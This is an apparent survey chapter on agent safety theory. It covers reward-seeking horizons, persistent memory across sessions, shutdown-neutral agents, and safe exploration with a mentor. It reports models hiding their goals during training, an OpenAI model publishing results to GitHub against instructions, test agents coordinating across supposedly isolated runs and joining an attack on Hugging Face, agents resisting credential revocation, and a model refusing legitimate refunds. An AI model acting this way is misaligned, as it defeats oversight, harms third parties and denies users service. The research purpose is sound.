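The longer goal might come more naturally for several reasons. A goal such as solving a maths problem has no deadline, so a model with five minutes to work may still prefer that someone solves the problem next week rather than never. A model may also track time in steps or words, which don't correspond to any fixed period outside training. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the text that models learn from usually describes an AI as a single entity with one name. A model that wants reward for "itself" might therefore count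 every copy that runs on the same weights as itself.

These considerations make the second premise plausible but do not establish it. Carlsmith notes that people who reflect on their goals often still choose short-term ones. He also notes that much of a model's good performance may come from task-specific habits, which need not form a goal, whether short-term or long-term.

Approval for individual steps, as in MONA, might favour either long-term goals or goals limited to a single step. If an overseer rewards the actions that she expects to raise a company's long-term profit, a model that aims at long-term profit may score best. Redwood Research suggests that separate approval for each action could instead produce a model whose goals concern one action at a time. The outcome may depend on how the particular network generalises, which the theorem about MONA doesn't address.

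Training selects against the longer-term goal whenever acting on it reduces reward. For example, a model earns nothing if it spends its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the maths problem this century. Developers can deliberately create situations where pursuing the longer-term goal reduces reward, for instance by offering the model fewer coins now in return for more later and penalising it if it accepts. How well this works depends on whether the choices in training resemble the ones the model will face afterwards.

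How strongly training opposes the longer goal also depends on whether episodes can affect each other:

| | Credit within each episode | Selection on the total over many episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes can't affect each other | No direct pressure either way | No direct pressure either way |
| Episodes can affect each other | Helping later episodes costs reward | Helping later episodes can earn reward |

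Isolating episodes stops training from rewarding influence on later episodes, but it also stops training from penalising a model that would attempt such influence if it could. The LessWrong post gives the example of several copies of a model working on shared code, with separate rewards for each part. A copy that neglects its own part to help another loses reward, so this training works against goals that cover all the copies. According to the post, current training mostly lacks such pressure, though training with interacting episodes will probably become more common.

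The fourth premise makes these penalties less reliable. A model that understands its training can turn down the offer of more coins later, to avoid an update that would change its goal. But it has to recognise the test and predict the update's effect correctly. The post argues that a model that seeks reward across episodes may be especially bad at this, because it often has tempting chances to help another copy. Such a model also differs from one that seeks reward only in the current episode mainly in what it counts as itself, so a small update might turn one into the other.

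Carlsmith also considers a route in which training extends a goal's time horizon because the longer horizon improves the model's score. Gradient descent works by small changes, so each small extension would have to raise reward. Extending the horizon from an hour to a day may not help if the model expects another update within the day. He doesn't rule this route out, because training can find paths through billions of parameters that nobody would guess.

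Assuming a near-future model seeks reward for its own sake, the LessWrong post tentatively gives a 55 per cent chance that the model seeks reward only within the episode, a 25 per cent chance that it seeks reward beyond the episode and protects that goal during training, and a 20 per cent chance that it seeks reward beyond the episode without protecting the goal.

### Evidence that could tell these goals apart

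Carlsmith suggests taking models that don't yet understand their situation, training them on episodes of different lengths, and then testing whether they will accept fewer coins now in exchange for more later. Such models have no strategic reason to hide their preferences, so their choices would be fairly direct evidence about which goals training produces. It would be less clear whether a more capable model trained on other tasks would develop the same goals.

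For a model that does understand its situation, developers can use what *Scheming AIs* calls an "honest test". They might truthfully offer the model control of its own reward inside a sealed system. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if the developers will then refuse to deploy it. A model with goals beyond the episode might decline in order to be deployed. A well-behaved model, or one that doesn't believe the offer, might also decline, so only acceptance would be informative.

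Models' written reasoning hasn't settled the matter either. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what their graders wanted. Its definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value a grader's approval for itself and models that use approval to protect another goal. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses similar reasoning from late in the training of o3, an older OpenAI model. The author's reading is that "we can't tell what it is", though some readers had concluded that o3 was just seeking reward on the episode.

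Experiments that change a model's beliefs could give clearer answers. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes how researchers can do this by training a model on invented documents about what graders reward, or by inserting a sentence into its reasoning and letting it continue from there. To test for longer-term goals, researchers could use invented documents to teach two copies of a model that a certain action slightly lowers the current score. The first copy would also be taught that the action raises the scores of later runs, and the second that it has no further effect. If only the first copy took the action, this would be evidence that the model cares about later episodes. If neither did, the model might be indifferent to later episodes, or it might have recognised the experiment and be protecting its goal.

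## Persistent memory and shared storage in deployed agents

A deployed agent can affect its own later sessions even if its weights never change, training never rewarded it for doing so, and each session aims only to do its own job. Suppose a maintenance agent restarts a service on Monday to clear an error, and writes in its notes that a restart fixes this error. On Tuesday, a new session with an empty context encounters the same error, reads the note, and restarts the service while customers are using it.

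### How one session affects another

The agent might instead have scheduled a nightly restart, which would run whether or not a later session read about it. If several agents share a folder, a colleague's agent may read the note too. If two copies of the agent work on the server at once, one may restart the service while the other is measuring how fast it responds.

| What links the sessions | Example | What would break the link |
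|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes | "A restart fixes this error" | Clearing the notes |
| Changed files, accounts and schedules | A restart every night | Restoring every system the agent can change |
| A shared workspace | Another agent reads the note | Separate storage for each agent |
| Copies working at once | A restart spoils another copy's measurement | A separate server for each copy |

Clearing an agent's notes doesn't cancel a scheduled nightly job, and restoring a server at midnight doesn't stop copies of the agent from affecting each other when they share it during the same afternoon. Identical weights are less of a problem. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but if each works on its own fresh server, their runs are still independent samples of that model's behavior.

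Deleting a note may not remove its contents from an agent's memory, because the agent may have copied them into a summary. Ding and colleagues list five properties that stored state should keep, including that a deletion reaches everything derived from the deleted record and that people can trace what to undo. An agent that resets after every task satisfies all five trivially because it has no stored state. In the 435 works they surveyed, researchers focused more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it or recovering from errors in it.

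Some effects spread beyond the operator's systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the result only to an internal chat channel, but it published it on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already used the method in their own record attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same problem, had also used it, and resetting OpenAI's systems could not have kept the two models' runs separate.

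### More information, less independence

Notes can make an agent's situation more like the Markov model. In the server example, two slow readings in a row justify a repair but one does not. Suppose a session ends after the first slow reading, and the second comes in the next session. If the agent finds a note of the first reading, it repairs the server. If it finds no note and assumes that the server was running an hour ago, it waits.

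The same note means that the second session's behaviour depends on the first. Let W_i be the condition of the outside world when session i begins, and M_i the contents of the agent's memory. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, write the change in memory as

$$M_{i+1}=\Psi\big(M_i,\Phi(\tau_i)\big)$$

where τ_i is the record of session i, Φ extracts lessons from it, and Ψ decides which lessons to keep. If W and M together include everything that carries over, the sequence of sessions is a Markov process, but the sessions are not independent. They are independent if every session begins with the same W and M, which is what a tester arranges by resetting both. A theorem that needs only the Markov property may survive the loss of the reset, while a statistical argument that treats sessions as separate trials does not. Storing a complete log also changes which goals a power-seeking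 theorem counts, as in the dispute over unrolling.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured how much agents gain from memory in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In their tests, an agent learns a fact, such as an agreed refund, in one session and needs it in a later one. Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini never succeeded on these tasks. On the easiest tasks, every memory design they tried raised its success rate to between 55 and 100 per cent.

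Results were less reliable when the fact had changed since the agent first stored it. A design that fetched the passages most similar to the current request often returned the old and new values together, and its success rate ranged from 30 to 95 per cent across three models and the three kinds of work. Designs that rewrote a summary after each session, or overwrote old facts, succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time. In 55 tests of the similarity-based design, GPT-4.1-mini had the latest value in its context but acted on it in only 30, according to an automatic count that misses some cases where the agent reworded the value.

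A note is therefore better treated as an observation than as part of the true state. In the server example, a note that the server is running has a 0.9 chance of being right after one hour and, if nobody repairs the server, a 0.48 chance after seven. To correct for this, an agent needs to know both when the note was written and how quickly servers degrade.

The origin of a note also matters. Claude Opus 4.8 could read full transcripts of the earlier sessions, but it completed only 75 per cent of one set of refund tasks on which three other models had perfect scores. It quoted the right amounts, then declined to pay because the only support for them was its own earlier messages, which repeated what the user had claimed. Mishra and Mishra think this may be prudent, since a fraudster could plant a false agreement in the same way. The result comes from one set of 50 sessions per memory design,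 so it is weak evidence of how common such caution is.

Their early trials also had a small leak between tests. In the first session, the user mentioned the refund and told the agent not to issue it yet, but some agents issued it anyway. The later test checked only whether the customer had received the refund, so these agents would have passed it without doing anything more. An agent with no memory would have passed the same way, because the refund carried over in the customer's account.

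Mishra and Mishra changed the scoring so that an agent passes only if the required result appears during the test. In the 9,940 sessions of their first study, 22 tests began with the result already in place, and the new rule counts them as failures. This prevents false passes, but a test's score still depends on what happened before it. To make the tests independent, they would have to restore the customer's account before each one.

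### Failures as harmless memory accumulates

An agent's failures may increase over several months because its memory grows or because its work becomes harder. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran email assistants, one of them without memory, on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated as the company's troubles deepened, even for the assistant without memory, so the rise couldn't be attributed to memory alone.

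Their solution, the trigger-probe protocol, keeps the test questions fixed and varies only the memory. The researchers clear the agent's memory, replay the first ℓ messages of a stream, and take a snapshot of what the agent has stored. They then ask the 40 test questions, or probes, without letting the agent store anything about them. They repeat this every 200 messages, and also give each probe to the same model with no memory.

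A reply counts as a memory-induced violation if it is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. Let U_a(x, ℓ) be 1 if this happens for memory design a on probe x, and 0 otherwise. For a set of probes 𝒯, the failure rate is

$$q_a(\ell)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal T}U_a(x,\ell)$$

The experiments used eight memory designs in three office settings: an invented medical practice, an invented university registrar's office, and the Enron mailboxes. None of the messages came from an attacker. In one kind of failure, information leaked between people, as when an assistant retrieves one diabetic patient's records while answering a different one. Summaries caused another kind of failure. In one case, the agent stored two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, as a range for European staff. When a third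 employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

In the invented offices, designs that searched widely through old messages reached failure rates of about 30 to 50 per cent as memory grew. A design that kept only the most recent messages usually stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. This fits the model above, because a fixed-size buffer links each session only to the few before it, and the links stop accumulating once the buffer is full. Failure rates on the Enron mail followed the same pattern but were lower, roughly 5 to 15 per cent.

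The researchers also shuffled the messages, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. The upward trend mostly persisted, although rates fell substantially for a design that arranges its memory as a tree. So for most designs, a model of the agent needs to include the memory's contents but may not need the order in which they arrived.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose probes that had already made at least one design fail in a pilot, so these percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary request goes wrong. If the pilot used a well-filled memory, this choice could itself produce a rising curve. A random sample of harmless requests, which avoids that problem, showed the same trend at lower rates.

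The language model that judged the replies is a bigger concern. When a person checked 855 pairs of replies, the judge had caught every memory-induced violation that the person found, but half of the violations it reported were false. For example, it flagged a reply in which the registrar's assistant told a student his own graduation status. The researchers argue that such errors raise the failure rate equally at every memory length, so they can't create a trend.

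Their own figures cast doubt on this. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of safe replies written without memory (35 of 772) and 16.5 per cent of those written with it (112 of 678). Since false alarms were more common with memory than without, they may also be more common with a long memory than a short one. But the basic contrast doesn't depend on the judge, because the person found 83 unsafe replies without memory and 177 with it.

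A second experiment, on the platforms OpenClaw and SecLaw, tested agents that work directly with a user's files and commands and keep their notes as plain text. Each of 20 tests began with a note the agent had written about a routine job, such as a health check. Following the note uncritically would expose a password or similar secret. The researchers used unique strings as the secrets, so a program could search for them in the agent's replies, files and logs, and no judge was needed. They then added up to 20,000 tokens (word pieces) of harmless, unrelated notes.

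The failure rate rose with the amount of added text in all seven combinations of model and platform that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested, and no agent pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4's failure rate reached 10 per cent on OpenClaw and 30 per cent on SecLaw, but the individual figures are imprecise because they represent two and six failures in 20 tests. The risky note was the same at every length, so the rise must come from the text around it. The researchers suggest that long notes draw attention away from safety instructions, and that frequent mentions of configurations make access to secrets seem routine. Testing notes of the same length about an unrelated subject, such as cooking, would help separate the two explanations.

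They also built a monitor that examines what the agent has retrieved before it writes an office reply. It caught 97 per cent of violations at the medical practice and 98 per cent at the registrar's office. The combined scores they report imply that a little under half of its warnings were false at the practice and about 60 per cent at the registrar's office. The monitor was also trained on labels that relied on the same faulty judge. It may still be useful where a false warning does little harm, for example if the agent then answers again without its memory.

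### Test runs that were not separate

In July 2026, agents in a set of cybersecurity tests at OpenAI communicated with one another when they should have been working alone. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, an isolated computing environment. But many of the runs could reach the same internal service, where agents could find what others had left.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators note that their data omitted a small part of the activity and that they relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable,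 for the analysis.

The links also connected agents that ran at different times. In May, an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that such communication often began with a note that an agent left as external memory for itself. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage, which cleared the messages. Agents had restored the link by 8 July, and others that started on 10 and 11 July joined them. Earlier runs could therefore still affect a run that started with a new container and an empty context.

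One run's result could also depend on choices made in another. According to METR, some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the other agents. A tester who read only one such run would see an agent making poor choices, because the benefits appeared in other runs.

This matters for the earlier rule that 3,000 independent runs without a violation can rule out a violation rate above 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose the runs take place in three batches of 1,000, and the agents in each batch share so much information that either all of them misbehave or none do. At the same confidence level, three batches without a violation can't rule out a 0.63 chance that the next batch misbehaves. Even if the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of only 0.01, 1,200 runs are about as informative about the average rate as 92 independent ones.

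The links between agents were uneven across the tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. METR adds that some tasks were impossible because of design mistakes. An average over all tasks could therefore make the runs look nearly independent even though agents with the broken tasks were closely linked.

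The incident shows that testers can't treat runs as independent merely because they intended to isolate them. It doesn't show how often deployed agents form such links, because the tests used weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products and an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

### From one session to a month of use

Suppose p_i is the chance of a violation in session i, given that none has happened before. For n sessions, whether or not they are linked,

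$$P(\text{no violation})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A test that starts clean estimates only p₁. If 3,000 such tests find no violation, p₁ is probably below 0.001. An agent that resets before each session and faces similar work has the same chance of a violation every time. Its chance of at least one violation in a month of 200 sessions is then at most about 18 per cent.

Now suppose the agent keeps its notes, and its chance of a violation rises steadily from 0.001 in the first session to 0.02 in the last. The chance of at least one violation in the month is then about 88 per cent. The two agents could have identical results in the single-session test. Memory can also make an agent safer, for instance by storing the engineer's corrections, but a test from a clean start can't detect that either.

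Long runs can also cause failures within a single session. OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model built for long tasks and found failures its earlier tests missed. The model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and sometimes it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. It concluded that tests should match real use in length as well as content.

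When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new monitor and other safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. But a replay doesn't repeat the original run exactly, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If no unwanted action gets through in a replay, it may be because the agent never attempted one this time.

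Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe to use, should report measurements over time. Their perspective article has no new data, but the arithmetic above supports the recommendation. Snapshots like those of Al-Tawaha and colleagues can estimate the chance of failure at several points in the month with few resources. But they leave out feedback, because the agent stores nothing about the probes. Only a test that lets the agent continue would show whether an unsafe reply enters its memory and makes the next one more likely.

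Researchers already run sequences of tasks for other purposes. Jiang and colleagues measured the efficiency of two agent frameworks that had similar success rates on single tasks. When they repeated a task, one framework's token use fell by about 68 per cent as it learned from experience. The other framework's token use barely fell, and it rose when they inserted unrelated tasks. A tester could also record violations in the same sequences.

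To find out whether a problem comes from the agent's notes, the server, or both together, engineers could run the same month of work under four conditions: resetting both between sessions, only the notes, only the server, or neither. If failures rise only when the notes are kept, whether or not the server is reset, the notes are probably responsible. If failures rise only when both are kept, the agent may be acting on notes that refer to its own earlier changes to the server.

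For a claim about whole months, each month-long run counts as one observation. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one month in 100 contains a violation takes about 300 runs with no violations, or 60,000 sessions. At the average price that Mishra and Mishra paid for their short simulated sessions, this would cost about $109, but real maintenance work would cost far more. The runs must also actually be separate, which testers could check by placing a different marker in each run's files and searching all the other runs for it.

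## Results that need a definite end or a fresh start

Resets between runs give a tester independent results. Some theorems depend more heavily on the boundaries of a run, because their conclusions can be false if the run stops at the wrong state or the world doesn't reset afterwards.

### Reward shaping and the last state

An agent learns slowly if it gets no reward until it finishes a long task, so developers often add smaller rewards for progress. These rewards can change what the agent does. For example, if it gets a bonus each time it enters an area and loses nothing by leaving, its best strategy may be to enter and leave forever.

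Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that bonuses of a certain form leave the optimal policies of an MDP unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for each step from s to s′:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a run of N steps, the potential of every state in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. These cancel, so the return with shaping is

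$$U_\Phi=U+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

where U is the original return. No action can change Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the term with Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero, so the policies keep their order. If the run stops, that term remains, and the agent may be able to choose the state it stops in.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. The first has a potential of 1,000, the second has a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore wrongly chooses the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

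Leaving out the bonus for the last step doesn't help, because the total then depends on the potential of the state before that step. Setting the potential to zero at whatever state a run stops in fixes the problem, and this must include runs that stop at a step limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. More generally, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that the leftover term not depend on the agent's actions.

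The maintenance agent on daily shifts shows what this remedy does. In its last hour, it prefers waiting, which earns 4, to repairing a degraded server, which earns nothing. Suppose a designer adds shaping without discounting and uses the server's values in the endless version of the task as potentials: 91.7 for running, 82.6 for degraded and 0 for shut down. Repairing now leads to a total of 91.7, and waiting to 4 + 0.8 × 82.6, or about 70, so the agent repairs. If the final potentials are set to zero, it waits again. The term that Grześ removes is in effect a reward for the condition the agent leaves the server in. That reward is a mistake if the engineer restores the server at midnight, but if she doesn't, the objective that includes it may be closer to what she wants than the original.

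Some developers keep the final potential term on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves final potentials above zero because the agent then learns faster, even though this gives up the guarantee. Developers may also keep the term by accident when they use runs of limited length to train an agent for endless work. With γ = 0.99, discounting leaves 37 per cent of the final potential after 100 steps, but only 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

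Shaping doesn't depend on the Markov property in the same way. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) reports that earlier researchers had extended shaping to POMDPs, and it allows potentials that depend on any set of variables, including past episodes. The cancellation still works for these potentials, but the problem with the last state remains.

### Agents with no preference about length

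An agent's influence over how a run ends complicates the shaping theorem. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that have no reason to use such influence, because they have no preference about when they shut down.

He had earlier proved a theorem about why such a preference is dangerous, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. If it prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the outcome it expects after one, it reliably prevents the press. This follows from six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, including that it doesn't mind having interfered with the button. Thorstad objects that people usually ask an agent to stop before they press the button. The request is evidence that carrying on would do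 harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes would mind defying it.

Thornley's proposal avoids this dispute by removing the preference that the theorem needs. He calls the condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run. The agent may prefer collecting two coins in ten steps to collecting one in ten steps, but it has no preference between either of these and any run of twenty steps.

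Having no preference between two runs is different from being indifferent. Suppose the agent considered a long run with three coins exactly as good as a short run with one coin, and exactly as good as a short run with two. The two short runs would then be equally good, but the agent prefers two coins to one. POST therefore requires incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of runs, neither is better and they aren't equally good.

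Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, keeps an agent neutral. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* describes a neutral agent as one that "never pays costs to shift probability mass between different trajectory-lengths". If blocking the button costs one coin, the agent would have one coin fewer in both short and long runs, and it has no preference for long runs that could make up for the loss.

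Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train such agents in gridworlds. Their reward function discounts what the agent earns from a length it has already chosen in earlier runs. An agent that remembered those runs could satisfy it by taking turns, so the method leads to random choice only if the agent's memory resets between runs. If P(l) is the probability that the agent brings about a run of length l, C is the number of coins it collects and C*_l is the most it could expect to collect in l steps, the two measures of success are

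$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l),\qquad \text{Usefulness}=\sum_l P(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C\mid l]}{C^*_l}$$

The agents learned to do well on both. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) repeated this with deep reinforcement learning and got nearly the best possible scores. These results come from small worlds where a visible button changes the length of the run, so they are weak evidence that a trained agent would also be neutral about other ways of staying on.

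Thorstad's main complaint is how much a neutral agent gives up. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run two. An agent that always extends the run collects two, while a neutral agent averages 1.5, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad says the loss can be as large as one likes, which is true of the number of coins. As a share of what the extending agent collects, the loss can't exceed half with two equally likely lengths, though it could approach nine-tenths with ten. The loss arises only where the agent can affect when it stops.

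Counting steps is easy in a gridworld, where shutdown ends everything the agent does. But suppose the maintenance agent can give up 1 unit of reward to schedule a nightly job or start a copy of itself elsewhere, and the job or copy will keep running after the engineer stops the original process, producing 5 units of value. If length means the number of steps the original process takes, a run with the copy and a run without it can have the same length. POST then allows the agent to prefer the run with the copy, and if the agent values what happens after it stops, neutrality doesn't prevent it from giving up the 1 unit of reward.

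Designers could define a trajectory as lasting until every copy and job has stopped. A neutral agent then wouldn't sacrifice anything to leave a copy behind, because that would only change the trajectory's length. But it also wouldn't sacrifice anything to cancel an old job that ought to stop, or to set up a lasting backup that the engineer had asked for. Once a job exists that will never stop, every trajectory is endless, so they all have the same length and POST no longer rules out any preference.

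Neither definition covers the case where an engineer revokes the agent's credentials but leaves its process running. Revoking the credentials doesn't shorten the run, so the agent can prefer to keep them and may resist losing them.

### Two unlabelled doors

A trap is a state from which good outcomes can no longer be reached. The shut-down server is a trap because the agent can't turn it back on. Gathering fresh data can help a learner recover from a new software release, but not from a trap.

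Regret measures how much reward a learner loses because it has to learn. It is the total reward the best policy would have earned over T steps minus the total the learner earned. A learner guarantees low regret if its regret grows more slowly than T in every world it might face, so that its average loss per step goes to zero.

Suppose a learner stands in front of two identical doors. Behind one, every step earns 1 forever. Behind the other, every step earns 0 forever. Neither room has a way out, and waiting outside earns 0. In world 1 the good door is on the left, and in world 2 it is on the right. Let p be the probability that the learner opens the left door within T steps, and q the probability that it opens the right one. Until it opens a door it sees the same things in both worlds, so p and q are the same in both. The best policy earns T, and a learner that doesn't open the good door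 earns nothing. Therefore

$$\text{Regret}_1\ge(1-p)T,\qquad \text{Regret}_2\ge(1-q)T$$

The regrets in the two worlds add up to at least (2 − p − q)T. Since the learner can open only one door, p + q is at most 1, so the sum is at least T. Any learner therefore has a regret of at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds.

If someone returned the learner to the doors after every H steps, it would lose at most H in total, because one bad episode would show it which door to use. This works only if the learner remembers earlier episodes when the world resets. If it forgot the result each time, it would keep losing at least half of the possible reward in one of the worlds.

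Some prior knowledge of which actions cause irreversible harm would also help. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that for any task people can do, somebody already has this knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it to the algorithm. A language model has read a great deal about which commands destroy data, so it can recognize many harmful actions without trying them. The argument still applies to actions it has no information about, such as running an undocumented script on one company's server.

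Some measures of regret leave out the lasting loss from entering a trap. In one that Kosoy describes, each episode begins where the last one ended, and the learner is compared with the best policy from there. Once the learner is in the bad room, no policy can earn anything, so its regret from then on is zero. Learners designed to do well on this measure explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. If an agent picks at random between two actions a tenth of the time, and one of them leads to a trap, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of falling in within 100 steps. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility also compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation, so an agent can satisfy it while in a trap.

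### Assuming a way back

The usual response is to assume that every state can be reached from every other, which makes the MDP "communicating". An algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) then has regret of at most DS√(AT), up to constant and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T is the number of time steps. D, the diameter, is the expected time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest.

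In the example, if the agent could return from the bad room in D steps, the loss would fall from T/2 to about D. The guarantee is useful when D is much smaller than the agent's total running time. Restoring a server from a clean image might take an hour. But no sequence of actions will make a published password secret again, so the assumption is false for an agent that can publish one.

### Asking a mentor

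Kosoy's agent can delegate a decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each specifying how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it hasn't discarded as too improbable, and delegates if any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action in that state.

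At the two doors, each hypothesis implies that the advisor would never open the door that is best under the other hypothesis. The agent therefore delegates once, sees which door the advisor opens, and needs no further help.

The theorem assumes that the world is a finite MDP whose state the agent can see, that the agent knows the rewards, and that the truth is on its list. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε. Measured on a scale where the most anyone could lose is 1, regret is then at most

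$$C\Big(N^6\ln N\,\big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\big)(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

if γ is close enough to 1. C is a constant, |𝒜| is the number of actions, and t̄ reflects how costly mistakes outside traps can be. The number of delegations grows roughly like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). When the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold.

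The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. One who chose at random among the safe actions would meet the conditions, and the agent could end up far better than its teacher. But the advisor can never make a fatal mistake, because the agent treats anything the advisor might do as safe. An engineer who deletes the wrong volume once in a thousand nights doesn't qualify. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of hypotheses, N, grows. With 100 hypotheses, the factor N^(6/4) alone is 1,000, so, leaving C aside, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps.

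*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the reward for each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so an agent's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of its rewards. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from what a mentor does when the agent asks for help. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

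"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" assumes "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. This assumption alone doesn't prevent catastrophe. The paper proves that if the agent asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case, even with a mentor who never fails.

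To see why, suppose situations are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into a million equal sections. Each section has its own right action, and with L = 1 a wrong one carries an average risk of one in four million. An agent that acts 100 million times and asks 100,000 times can ask about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 45 million mistakes. Its chance of survival is about e^(−11), or roughly one in 80,000.

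The agent needs some pattern in the mentor's behaviour that it can learn. The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many situations a class of rules can label in every possible way. It also limits how far an adversary can concentrate the situations on particular points, though a stricter measure of the class removes the need for this limit. The agent mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, and learning keeps the number of mistakes small. To limit the harm from each mistake, the agent asks the mentor when its situation is far from every one in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action.

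*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. It proves that the total reward an agent loses compared with the mentor over T steps is at most T + 1 times the paper's bound on the total extra risk. Even a fixed 1 per cent chance of falling into a trap can reduce expected reward by T/100, which grows as fast as T. The total risk therefore has to go to zero, and a low average risk per step isn't enough.

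With n as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Result | What the mentor must do | Shortfall | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Avoid every trap, and sometimes act optimally | (1−γ)^(1/4) of the maximum, against the best policy | (1−γ)^(−1/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Follow a learnable policy that carries over to similar situations | T^(−1/(2n+1)) in the chance of survival, against the mentor | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
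| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in total reward, against the mentor | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The mentor in the last two rows may make fatal mistakes, but the agent is then guaranteed only to be about as safe as the mentor. On the 2025 bound, an agent that acts 100 million times asks for help in about 1 per cent of steps if n, the number of dimensions, is 1, and in about 43 per cent if n is 10. With ten dimensions, reaching 1 per cent would take 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent data in advance would reduce this considerably.

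Both the agent and the mentor have to see the whole state. An engineer who chooses her answer from a status light doesn't meet this condition, because her policy doesn't depend on the server's true condition. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar its situation is, which nobody yet knows how to build. The mentor's policy is fixed, so the guarantee doesn't allow for answers that go out of date, as the engineer's old approvals could.

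### Learning which actions can be undone

An agent might need less help if it could tell in advance which steps are irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) that learns this from the order of events in sampled trajectories. If one state comes before another but never after it, the agent infers that it can't return from the second to the first. The method has a theoretical basis but no bound on regret.

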